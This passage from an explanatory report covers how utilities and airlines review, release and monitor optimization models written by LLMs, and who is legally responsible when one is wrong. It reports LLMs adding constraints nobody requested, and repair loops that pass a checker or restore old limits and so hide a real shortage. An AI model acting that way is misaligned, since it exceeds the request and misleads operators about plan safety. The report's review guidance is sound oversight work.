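| 4. Read the model | Domain expert and modeller, separately: the rules in plain words, the equations and the code | Each person's findings, before they compare them | A missing, wrong or unsupported rule | Proposal |
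| 5. Solve past days | Modeller and operator: plans from the new and existing models, side by side | Every difference and its cause | A difference that nobody can explain | Practice |
| 6. Check the plan | Grid security staff or crew legality staff: the plan, and data from the company's own systems | Any broken limit or rule | Any broken limit or rule | Practice |
| 7. Release | An approver who didn't write the model: all the records so far | Exact version, permitted uses and expiry date | A missing record, or any change since the checks | Practice for grid data, proposal for LLM-written models |
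| 8. Monitor | Operator: live plans and results | Overrides and their reasons | A broken limit, or data outside the approved range | Practice, with a proposed fallback |

Release is the recorded decision to let people carry out the model's plans. Step 6 continues after release, because a model that worked on past days can still produce a bad plan tomorrow.

The automatic tests come before the reading because they usually take little time, and a failure can save the experts from reading a version that will change anyway. The experts shouldn't see the test results until they have written down their own findings, because a list of passed tests could make them read less carefully.

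### Confirming a heatwave request

Suppose an operator types, "Lower the line limits for tomorrow's heatwave." The grid is the small one with a city that needs 120 MW. Each line can carry 70 MW, and the approved model already requires the grid to survive any single line outage. The model's current plan has plant 1 producing 70 MW and the city plant 50 MW, for $4,400.

The request omits the lines, the hours, the new limits and the type of limit. In its manual on transmission operations, PJM (2026) requires a normal limit for continuous use and three emergency limits for each line. Flows have to stay within the normal limit while everything works, and within the emergency limits after a failure. Limits can also come from heat, voltage or stability (Federal Register, 2024), and hot weather directly lowers only those that come from heat.

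The domain expert also needs to know whether the 70 MW figure already allows for the heat. *Managing Transmission Line Ratings*, from the US energy regulator FERC, required limits that follow the air temperature. PJM switched to them on 4 March 2026 and now adjusts its limits every hour, using forecasts for 47 regions up to ten days ahead. On such a grid, the right response may be to change nothing, because a further cut could count the heat twice.

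Suppose the 70 MW figures are based on mild weather. The confirmed request might then be: "From 14:00 to 20:00 local time tomorrow, set the normal and emergency limits of all three lines to 60 MW."

The 60 should come from the engineers responsible for the lines, not from the LLM. At PJM, the companies that own the lines provide the limits. If PJM and an owner disagree about a limit, PJM uses the lower figure until they resolve the disagreement. The lower figure is the cautious choice for a line limit, but the higher figure is usually safer for a demand forecast or a reserve requirement.

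Confirming what each number means is worth the effort even with a strong LLM. In *OR-Space*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 20 LLMs build optimization models from business documents and data files. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 28 of 100 tasks. The researchers traced 11 of these failures to data that the LLM had misinterpreted or put in the wrong place, eight to invented constraints and only six to mistakes in the mathematics. One task had 10 training jets in the first year and 15 in the second, and each jet could train five pilots a year, for a total of 125 pilots. The LLM added combat jets that weren't in the request, and its model ran normally but returned 25.

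Six of the LLMs also worked from a single text with all the documents and data. They scored 8.2 percentage points higher on average than when they had to find the information in separate files. The record from step 1 should therefore be one document containing every value, which is also easier for people to check.

### An edit or a new model

The heatwave request needs only new numbers. Other requests need a new rule or a completely new model, and the review should grow accordingly.

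| Change | Example | What the LLM may change | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values | Line limits of 60 MW from 14:00 to 20:00 | Listed numbers, within an approved range | Old and new values side by side, tests of the affected limits, plan check |
| New rule | Choose which lines to disconnect | One new block of code | All eight steps, plus a test that costs don't change when the rule is off |
| New model | Schedule repair crews for the heatwave | Everything | All eight steps, with a longer trial |

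PJM also handles large changes differently from small ones. To change one line's limit temporarily, the owner submits a ticket and PJM reviews it. Changing the rules for setting limits takes much longer. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2025) lists five committees on the approval path for the new temperature rules, with a first reading on 22 January 2026, a vote on 19 February and a start date of 4 March.

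Restricted edits are safer mainly because they leave most of the model unchanged. In *ORLoopBench*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) gave LLMs optimization models that a planted error had made infeasible. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the whole model, the solver reported an optimum in 90% of cases, but only 28.2% kept the correct objective. An LLM that may edit only the faulty constraint can't damage the objective in this way, though it can still get the constraint wrong.

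Giving an LLM existing code doesn't by itself make it reliable. Zhou, Lu and colleagues also tested revisions, giving each LLM an older program and new requirements. GPT-5.4 scored 79%, up from 59% when it started from scratch. But four of the 20 LLMs did worse with the older program, including Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 68% to 45%. Some LLMs copied variable names and other leftovers that no longer made sense. Of all 2,000 revisions, 19.1% ran but returned the wrong value. The older programs were rules of thumb, not approved optimization models, so this is only indirect evidence about templates.

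An ordinary program should therefore enforce the restriction. For the heatwave, it could accept only a line, a type of limit, a time period and a value between 50 and 70 MW, then write that value into the approved model. Chehade and Zhu similarly restrict the LLM's answers about line switching to a fixed format, which a program can check before anyone acts on them.

Templates reduce flexibility. A template with one set of limits per line can't express "keep this line below 60 MW unless the hospital's other line fails." An LLM that has to choose a permitted edit may pick the closest one and drop the condition without warning. The template needs a "doesn't fit" option that sends the request to a modeller.

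Free generation can handle the hospital condition, but someone has to check every part of the result. That may be worthwhile for a study of new lines when there are weeks to do it, but a template is usually better for a schedule that a company produces every day.

### Testing and reading the heatwave edit

Li and Hai compare their tests to the questions an operations researcher asks about a junior colleague's model, such as whether a bigger budget would improve the plan and whether zero demand would cost nothing. The tester can ask similar questions about the heatwave edit and should write down the expected answers before solving.

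If either line into the city fails, the other can now carry only 60 MW. Plant 1 should therefore produce 60 MW and the city plant the other 60 MW, for 60 × $20 + 60 × $60 = $4,800. Several misreadings give a different result:

| Limits in the model | Plant 1 | City plant | Cost per hour | Check most likely to catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All limits 60 MW (correct) | 60 MW | 60 MW | $4,800 | |
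| All limits still 70 MW | 70 MW | 50 MW | $4,400 | Predicted cost |
| Normal limits 60 MW, emergency limits 70 MW | 70 MW | 50 MW | $4,400 | Predicted cost, or expert reading |
| Cut applied twice, to 50 MW | 50 MW | 70 MW | $5,200 | Confirmed request, or predicted cost |
| 60 MW, but with the hours read as UTC | 70 MW from 16:00 | 50 MW from 16:00 | $4,400 from 16:00 | Expert reading of the hourly values |

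The third row is the most deceptive because a reviewer who searches the model for the new limit will find it. The new limit has no effect, since no line carries more than 47 MW in normal operation. The emergency limits determine the plan, and they haven't changed. A test that only checks that the cost doesn't fall would pass this model, so the tester needs to check the result against the predicted $4,800.

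For a full grid, the tester has to get this prediction from a small copy of the model. On the full model, the tester can at least confirm that the lines that restricted yesterday's plan now carry less power.

The domain expert reads a table of the old and new limits for each line and hour. On the US East Coast in summer, 14:00 to 20:00 UTC is 10:00 to 16:00 local time. An expert who sees the limits return to 70 MW at 16:00 on a hot afternoon should notice the mistake quickly. The modeller checks that the edit changed nothing else.

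### Past days and the plan check

In operations research, a retrospective test runs a model on past data to see how its plans would have worked. The modeller could test the heatwave edit on a mild day, the hottest days of last summer, a day with a line outage and a day when operators overrode the schedule. On the mild day, with the edit switched off, the new and existing models should give the same cost. On hot days, differences between the two models should start near 14:00 and end near 20:00, allowing for plants that need time to start or ramp.

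A lower cost needs an explanation as much as a broken limit does. The existing model may also be wrong, so the operator should compare the plans with what staff did. Staff overrides may reveal rules that are missing from both models.

Choosing the days deliberately is better than taking the last 30. If an error affects one day in 50 at random, the chance that it affects none of the 30 days is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The modeller would also learn almost nothing from 30 spring days about how the model performs in a heatwave.

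After testing the new model on past days, the company can run it beside the existing one on live data without acting on its plans. PJM introduced its temperature-based limits in stages. Le (2026) reports in *FERC-881* that line owners tested the new tables in a training system until 5 November 2025 and had to submit final data by 10 December. Meanwhile, they kept the old tables up to date in the live system.

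The plan check comes next. Contingency analysis of the $4,400 plan would show that losing one line into the city puts 70 MW on the other, which can carry only 60 MW in the heat. But the analysis will detect this overload only if its own data contain the 60 MW limit. If the new limit appears only in the LLM's edit, the analysis will compare the 70 MW flow with the old 70 MW limit and pass the plan. The line owner should therefore enter the new limits in the company's ratings database, which the plan check reads directly.

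The plan check can't detect the double cut. The $5,200 plan is safe, and the company simply pays $400 an hour too much.

### Release, monitoring and the fallback

The approver releases one exact version of the model, with its data and solver settings. Ao and colleagues call for audit logs, reproducible solver versions, and validation by practitioners before deployment. The release record should also list the permitted uses and an expiry date. For the heatwave edit, the limits expire at 20:00 tomorrow so that nobody accidentally uses them later.

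In a separate manual on model updates, PJM (2026) describes a similar process for its network model. Each line owner has a named representative responsible for its part of the data. PJM normally updates the model four times a year, and each version has a data deadline and a planned date for going into use. The programs that calculate prices and dispatch plants also use the model, so an error can spread beyond the control room's displays.

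Some changes take longer. An owner may propose that PJM's analysis account for equipment that isolates faults automatically. PJM then publishes the details and waits at least 90 days before using the new assumption, unless reliability requires faster action. It reviews these assumptions every year.

Airlines publish less about how they change their scheduling models. A US airline needs FAA approval to change its operations specifications, which set out what flying it may do and under what conditions. That process isn't designed to approve scheduling software, so for a crew model the same eight steps are mostly a proposal. A crew planner would confirm the rule, a modeller would replay past months, and the legality checker would test each roster with release times from the airline's records.

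After release, the operator watches for warning signs that the company chose in advance, such as a rise in manual overrides. When one appears, the company returns to the last approved model and investigates. During the heatwave, that model would bring back the unsafe plan because it still has 70 MW limits. The company must therefore add the new limits to it, or the operator must keep the city plant at 60 MW by hand.

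### How many wrong models get through

Suppose 20 of every 100 LLM-written models are wrong and the automatic tests find 56% of those. The tests catch about 11 and leave about 9. If a reviewer then finds half of the remaining 9, 4 or 5 wrong models are left. In general, the number left is

$$W(1-t)(1-r)$$

where *W* is the number of wrong models, *t* is the share that the tests find, and *r* is the share that the reviewer finds *among the models that passed the tests*. A reviewer's overall success rate isn't enough to calculate this:

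| Reviewer | Wrong models left |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Finds half of the 9 that the tests missed | 4 or 5 |
| Finds 10 of the 20, all of which the tests also found | 9 |
| Finds 10 of the 20, including all 9 that the tests missed | 0 |

The reviewers in the last two rows are equally good on their own, but one catches none of the remaining errors and the other catches all of them. This is another reason for the domain expert to start from a personal list of rules.

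The 20 wrong models and the reviewer's 50% are assumptions. The 56% is a measurement, but it comes from planted errors and complete trusted rules. On models that an LLM wrote from the text, the more cautious version of Li and Hai's tests caught only 15.9% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the tests would miss about 17 of the 20, and a reviewer who found half of those would leave 8 or 9 undetected.

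Even with the better result, about one in 19 released models is wrong if the company rejects every model with a detected error and releases all 80 correct ones.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) offers some evidence that a separate checker helps. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, a loop with a separately trained checker rescued six answers, compared with two when the LLM that wrote the answers also checked them. The numbers are small, and Dastidar's company sells the system.

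### Why a repaired model needs new approval

Like ReLoop's false warnings, a false alarm can lead an LLM to change a correct model. In the heatwave model, a false alarm about the line between plants 1 and 2, which carries only 20 MW, might lead the LLM to add a stricter limit that nobody requested.

Dastidar gives a condition for when checking and repair help overall:

$$(1-p)\,c\,r > p\,f\,b$$

Here *p* is the share of models that are correct at the start, *c* is the share of wrong models that the checker flags, and *r* is the share of those flagged models that the repair fixes. The checker also wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct models, and the repair breaks a share *b* of those wrongly flagged models.

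Suppose a company has 80 correct models and 20 wrong ones, and the checker flags 16 of the correct models and 11 of the wrong ones. If the repair fixes half of the flagged wrong models and breaks a third of the flagged correct ones, it fixes five or six models and breaks about five, so the company gains almost nothing. These rates are assumptions. Dastidar saw no correct spreadsheet damaged in this way, but repair can damage correct optimization models.

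Wu and colleagues compared repair methods on 801 optimization models, 359 of which had the right value before repair. One general-purpose method fixed about 118 wrong models and broke about 30 correct ones. Their method, OPT-Kraken, limits each local repair to specified parts of the model and protects the rest. It fixed about 163 wrong models and broke two correct ones.

Of 330 models that had started with the wrong value, reviewers judged 2.7% faithful before OPT-Kraken's repairs and 51.8% after. Because many remained unfaithful, a model still needs approval after a successful repair run.

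*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that during repeated repair, a checker's acceptance rate can keep rising while the share of valid answers falls. The paper covers general LLM tasks, not optimization models, but repairing an optimization model until a checker accepts it carries the same risk.

A repair can also make the mathematics and the code agree on the wrong rule. In the toy-making problem, the mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, and the code required the opposite. Zhang and colleagues showed that the repair could follow either version, and the two would match afterwards either way. Only the request can settle which version is right, so a person who knows what the user meant has to check the model again after the repair.

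Sometimes a correct model has no feasible plan because the request contradicts itself. Suppose the line limits fell to 50 MW and the city plant could produce only 60 MW. If the grid had to survive an outage, the city would be 10 MW short. An LLM that keeps trying to repair the model could produce a feasible plan by restoring the old limits or dropping the outage rule, but this would hide a shortage that the operator urgently needs to know about in the heatwave. Xie proposes that systems separate modelling errors from contradictions in the request, and that they explain a contradiction to the user and stop.

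After any edit, the modeller should rerun all the automatic tests, and the experts should reread the affected parts. An ordinary program can enforce this by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved files and blocking live solves when the fingerprint has changed.

### When there are only minutes

Grid emergencies leave no time for an eight-step review. PJM requires its dispatchers to bring the flow on an overloaded line below the highest emergency limit within five minutes and below the short-term emergency limit within 15.

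Most of the review therefore has to happen beforehand. Before the summer, the company could put limits of 65, 60 and 55 MW through the full procedure. On the small grid, these limits cost $4,600, $4,800 and $5,000 an hour. During the heatwave, the LLM may propose only one of the three limits and the hours when it applies. The operator checks these and the expected cost, which takes about a minute, and the plan check still runs automatically.

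PJM has a similar procedure for its line limits. It keeps tables of limits for different temperatures. If the weather near a line differs from the weather assumed in the system, the dispatcher can switch to another set from the table, provided PJM and the line's owner agree and log the agreement. For lines with sensors that update the limits continuously, a program checks each new set and applies it if it passes. The operator can also switch to manual mode and approve each set.

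When no approved setting fits, PJM can approve an emergency change to a limit by phone, but the owner has to submit a ticket by the next business day. A company could handle an urgent edit to an LLM-written model the same way. Two people would agree on the new value, the edit would expire within hours, and the full review would follow the next day. This is reasonable for changing a single number, but for a new constraint it would be safer to keep the existing model and let the operator adjust the plan by hand.

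Pre-approved changes can conflict. On the small grid, lowering the line limits to 55 MW is safe on its own, and so is capping the city plant at 60 MW. With both changes, the city would be 5 MW short if it lost either of its lines. Ten on/off changes allow 1,024 combinations, so the company should approve a short list of combinations and block the rest.

Airlines can prepare for storms in a similar way. The approved recovery model could let the LLM set the longest permitted delay, mark an airport as closed or remove an aircraft from service. The crew rules would stay locked, and the legality checker would test the new duties before anyone called a crew.

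### Does review cancel the time saved?

Using an LLM may seem pointless if it writes a model in ten minutes and two experts then spend a day checking it. The automatic tests add little time, at least for small models, but the expert review adds a lot. There seem to be no published timings for expert review of LLM-written grid or airline models, so it is hard to tell whether using an LLM saves time overall.

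A fair comparison of the time spent has to include the review that a human-written model would need. Suppose a modeller takes 16 hours to write a model and colleagues take 10 hours to check it, for a total of 26. If the LLM version takes one hour to prepare and 20 hours to check, the company still saves five hours. If checking takes more than 25 hours, the company loses time. These figures are assumptions, and the real review time for LLM-written models could be higher because reviewers can't rely on a colleague to remember why each constraint is there.

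How often the company uses the model matters more. For a crew model that runs daily for 100 days, 20 hours of review comes to 12 minutes a day. For a model the company will use once, the same review is worthwhile only if a bad plan could do serious harm or waste a lot of money. Edits to an approved template need the least review, which is another reason to prefer templates for routine work.

The objection is strongest for urgent, one-off requests that don't fit any template, which are also the requests where an LLM's speed is most attractive. If the company can't complete the review in time, it should use the LLM's plan only as a suggestion and have an operator check it with the tools already in the control room.

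## Who is responsible for a wrong model

Suppose a utility's planner asks an LLM for the cheapest way to supply 90 MW in the next hour "with the usual reserve." Everyone in the office knows that this means 30 MW, but the planner doesn't specify it, and the model the LLM writes has no reserve rule. An expert looks at the model for ten minutes and approves it. As in the earlier example, the utility runs plant A alone, and when demand rises the operator has to cut off 5 MW of customers. One of them falls on a dark staircase and breaks a hip. Under the contract with the vendor of the LLM tool, the utility has to check all output itself.

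Being responsible for a wrong model can mean being the one who should have prevented the error, who has to answer to a regulator, who pays for any injuries, or who deserves the blame, and these may be different people.

| | Preventing the error | Answering to a regulator | Paying for harm | Moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Write "30 MW" | Rarely in person | Rarely, because the employer usually pays | Some, for relying on office knowledge the LLM didn't have |
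| Expert | Look for missing rules | Rarely, without a licence or certificate | Rarely, for the same reason | Depends on the time, information and authority the expert had |
| Utility | Organize a proper review | Yes, if it has the legal duty to hold reserve | Usually the first target of a claim | A lot, if it allowed only ten minutes |
| Vendor | Make the tool ask what "usual" means | Not under US grid standards, possibly under EU law | Up to the contract's limit, and possibly more in the EU | A lot, if it knew that the tool drops rules and kept quiet |

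All four could have prevented the error, and the user could have done it in seconds. The damages are a fixed sum, so if the vendor pays more, the utility pays less, but one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. The expert's careless reading doesn't excuse a vendor whose tool guesses when it should prompt the user.

### Reserve duties on US grids

In the United States, the organization responsible for holding reserve is normally the *balancing authority*, which keeps supply equal to demand in its area. This duty comes from mandatory reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and FERC approves. In an organized market such as PJM's, the balancing authority is the grid operator, not a utility that only owns power plants.

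NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires the balancing authority, or a group that shares reserves, to work out the largest loss of supply that a single failure could cause and then prepare at least that much reserve.

By this standard, the planner's 30 MW may have been too low from the start. Suppose the three plants were the whole area, with no help from neighbours and no plant that could start quickly. If only A and B run and A produces *a* MW, B produces 90 − *a* and has *a* − 30 to spare, so it is always 30 MW short of replacing A. The same goes for C. All three plants would have to run, at a cost of $2,650, and a model that correctly enforced the 30 MW could still produce a plan that breaks the standard. In a real area, 30 MW might be an agreed share of a larger group's reserve, and the expert should know whether it is.

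NERC rates failing to carry out the reserve process as a high-severity violation and having no process as a severe one. The organization needs a dated process and evidence that it reviews the process every year, and it has to keep its evidence for the current year and the previous three. Approval records for the optimization model would help provide that evidence.

NERC also requires the balancing authority to have a next-day plan that covers generation, expected demand and reserve (TOP-002), and to staff its control room with NERC-certified operators (PER-003). The balancing authority keeps the reserve duty even though its operators are certified, and it pays any penalties for breaking a standard, which can exceed $1 million a day. The expert who approved the model doesn't need a certificate for that job.

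Buying the tool from a vendor doesn't transfer the duty either. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) quotes NERC's rule that an organization may delegate a task but "remains solely responsible for compliance." The audits concerned cybersecurity, and the staff report isn't binding, but the failures it describes could easily happen with optimization models. One company hired a vendor to keep its firewall rules up to date and didn't notice that the vendor hadn't. Another left a vendor to scan for vulnerabilities, interpret the results and prioritize the fixes, and took no part in the analysis. Some vendors claimed their cloud services met the standards. The services controlled access to buildings as required but couldn't be shown to comply with other rules, and auditors found the customers non-compliant.

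Recent guidance on AI adds little about whether a model is correct. FERC staff published an audit report on 13 October 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the staff found that AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot were increasingly common inside protected grid networks, and that controls were generally adequate but companies differed in how they managed the tools' access. The report creates no new standard, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. The consultancy's own list of changes that should reopen an approval includes a new model version behind the same product name and any change to the points where a person has to approve an action. Both would matter for a tool that writes optimization models, since the vendor could replace the LLM after the utility had tested it.

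*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the body that monitors compliance with NERC standards in Texas, calls AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators". It recommends human review and fitting AI into the existing NERC framework. None of this guidance explains how to check an LLM-written model, so the balancing authority has the same reserve duty whether an engineer or an LLM wrote the model.

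### Airlines, dispatchers and pilots

US airline rules divide responsibility more explicitly. The FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), section 121.533 of the federal aviation regulations, makes the airline responsible for operational control of its domestic flights. The pilot in command and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning a flight before departure, delaying it and releasing it. The dispatcher also monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it can't continue safely. CustomsMobile's May 2025 copy of the rule has the same wording for these duties.

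The FAA (2010) confirmed in a legal interpretation that the pilot and the dispatcher are both responsible for a flight's release. If either refuses, the flight shouldn't leave as planned. But neither normally sees the optimization model that assigned the crew.

The rest rule prohibits an airline from scheduling a duty period without the required ten hours of rest, and it prohibits a pilot from accepting one. In the earlier example, the model counted rest from landing, and the crew's rest was 15 minutes too short. The airline breaks the rule by scheduling the pairing, and each pilot breaks it by accepting. The FAA can penalize the airline and take action against the pilots' certificates. The rule doesn't apply to the crew planner who approved the model or to the vendor.

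The pilots know that the airline released them at 22:30 and can count the hours to 08:15 themselves, so this is less unfair to them than it may look. They must also declare themselves fit for duty before the flight. Other limits are harder for a pilot to check alone. For example, a roster model that miscounts flight hours over the past four weeks could mislead a pilot who relies on the airline's records.

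The dispatcher's responsibility is less clear. The release has to comply with the FAA's regulations, including the rest rules, so a dispatcher who knows the crew is short of rest shouldn't release the flight. If the crew system wrongly shows that the crew has had enough rest, the dispatcher has a much better defence.

Rejecting a crew pairing can also disrupt flights, because an optimized schedule may have no spare crew. According to an FAA advisory circular, after the fatal crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000, US accident investigators recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. An airline that uses an LLM-written crew model should likewise not suggest that crew planners accept a pairing they have rejected in order to keep the schedule.

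If an illegal schedule contributes to an accident, injured passengers will normally claim against the airline. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline pay for such injuries up to a fixed limit, even if it did nothing wrong. The airline may then try to recover some of the money from the vendor, if their contract allows it.

### Is a planning tool a "safety component" in the EU?

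The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system can qualify either as part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment or by having a use listed in Annex III. Systems with a listed use are exempt if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

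According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the infrastructure part of that list covers AI meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't include air traffic. Whether it covers AI used for the grid depends on whether that AI counts as a "safety component."

Article 3(14) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The second part of that definition could cover almost any grid-planning tool, since a bad schedule can cause a blackout. But recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation, describes safety components of infrastructure much more narrowly, as components that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property and "are not necessary in order for the system to function."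 Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in data centres.

| What the LLM tool is for | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a day-ahead model that minimizes cost, with separate security checks | Probably not | Its purpose is economic, and a grid can't run without some schedule |
| Choosing lines to disconnect during a wildfire shutoff | Probably | Its purpose is to protect people and property |
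| Writing the outage check that decides whether a schedule is safe | Probably | A missing limit directly removes the protection |
| Writing the reserve rule inside a cost-minimizing model | Unclear | The rule protects customers, but the model also does ordinary scheduling |

The utility's tool in the example belongs in the last row. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Law firms that have read the draft think the category is narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes several conditions, all of which a system must meet, and William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure for a broad reading.

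A utility can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding an approver. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that under the draft, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. The utility's vendor might rely on the exemption, arguing that the LLM only does preparatory work for a human decision. That argument is weak if the approver has ten minutes and accepts nearly every model.

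The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude some software for traditional mathematical optimization. The LLM that writes the model is clearly AI, but the finished model and its solver may not be. A utility could use an LLM once to write a model, then run that model every day without any AI. It is unclear whether the LLM would then count as a component in running the electricity supply or just as a programming aid.

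Crew scheduling could count as high-risk under the employment part of the list, which includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A model that gives fewer flights to people who often call in sick might be covered, but one that assigns flights by licence and base probably isn't.

### Duties and dates under the AI Act

If the tool is high-risk, its *provider*, usually the vendor, must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The *deployer*, here the utility, must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

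A deployer can also become the provider. If a utility uses a general-purpose LLM for a high-risk purpose that the vendor didn't intend, the Act puts the provider's duties on the utility. An engineer could cause this by connecting a general chatbot to the outage-checking software without the legal department knowing.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates get some protection but can lose it if their design changes significantly.

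### Who pays for the harm

Vendors usually use contracts to limit what they owe. A contract may supply the software "as is," cap damages at a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Courts often enforce such terms between two companies, so the utility may recover little from the vendor. The cap doesn't limit a claim by the customer with the broken hip, who never signed the contract.

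In the United States, the customer would probably have to prove negligence, and electric utilities have unusual protection. New York's highest court let a grocery chain recover losses from the 1977 blackout in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), but only because the jury had found gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the same court rejected a claim against the utility by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs during that blackout, because the stairs were in a common area and the landlord had the contract for their electricity. The customer in the example could lose for the same reason, even if everyone agreed that the model was wrong.

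Where ordinary negligence is enough, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. One classic test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the burden of a precaution *B* with the probability *P* and size *L* of the loss it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL$$

Suppose a probe of the reserve rule costs $50 in staff time and has a 1% chance of preventing a power cut that would cost customers $50,000. The expected saving is $500, so the utility should run the probe. These numbers are made up, but a probe costs so little that the conclusion would hold even if they were very different.

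The utility can't fully defend itself by saying that nobody else in the industry runs such tests. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing into a storm without working radios, although most of the industry hadn't adopted them. The lack of published review procedures for LLM-written models therefore doesn't excuse a utility for having no procedure.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier to claim against the vendor. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must adopt it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and cloud software. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the vendor was careless.

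Courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The vendor can't exclude this liability by contract or pay the injured person less because the utility's expert also missed the error, but it may be able to recover part of the money from the utility.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The customer's broken hip would count, and the spoiled food in a home freezer might, but a factory's lost production would not. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

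The vendor could argue that the LLM-written model is only information or mere source code, which the directive's introductory text excludes. The customer would reply that the defective product is the tool that wrote the model. The vendor could also argue that a drafting tool with a clear warning is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. This argument would be weaker if the vendor had advertised that users no longer needed a modeller.

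In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a US federal appeals court treated an airport approach chart as a product. The chart's figures were correct, but it misleadingly drew two views of the approach at different scales. A dashboard that shows "reserve: satisfied" when the model counts idle plants as reserve could mislead an operator in much the same way.

### Decisions about AI output

No court appears to have decided who is liable for harm from an LLM-written optimization model. Decisions about other kinds of AI output have put the responsibility on those who used it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers.

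In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but held that lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate.

The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up each case in minutes, but a reviewer can't look up a missing constraint. *Mata* is therefore a better guide to what happens when someone skips an easy check than when a hard one fails. Neither decision divided the cost between a user and an AI vendor, which is likely to be the main dispute after a blackout.

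### An engineer's approval

Engineers have long faced a version of this problem when they sign other people's drawings. The ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) bars them from signing documents that fall outside their competence or that were not prepared under their direction and control.

The society's ethics board applied the code to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI-assisted software to produce design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions were wrong and that safety features required by local rules were missing. The board judged that the engineer had failed to exercise proper professional oversight, but it didn't object to the software.

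An expert who approves a grid model without looking for the reserve rule makes the same mistake. But such opinions aren't law, and many engineers at US utilities don't need a licence, because state laws often exempt people who work on their employer's own systems. The next day's generation schedule doesn't need an engineer's seal either. A utility could still adopt the same rule and let people approve only models they understand and have the power to change.

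### The moral crumple zone

If a wrong model causes a power cut, investigators will find one name on the approval form. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for what an automated system did despite having had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest the system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organization behind it.

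One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light only showed that the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts focused on the operators' mistakes more than on the misleading panel. People can misread a solver's "optimal" status in a similar way, because it only means that the solution is the best one for the model as written, even if the model is wrong.

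Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at taking over from it.

The expert in the example could end up in the same position. The vendor chose an LLM that fills gaps without asking, the utility allowed ten minutes for the review, and the planner left out the number. The expert controlled none of this. If the utility dismisses the expert and keeps the same procedure, the next approver will probably make a similar mistake.

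### Why the approver is still responsible

The argument doesn't excuse every approver. In 2018 an Uber test car with automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. US accident investigators criticized Uber's safety management and its poor supervision of drivers, and they found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had given the driver a job in which attention easily lapses, but the driver could still have watched the road.

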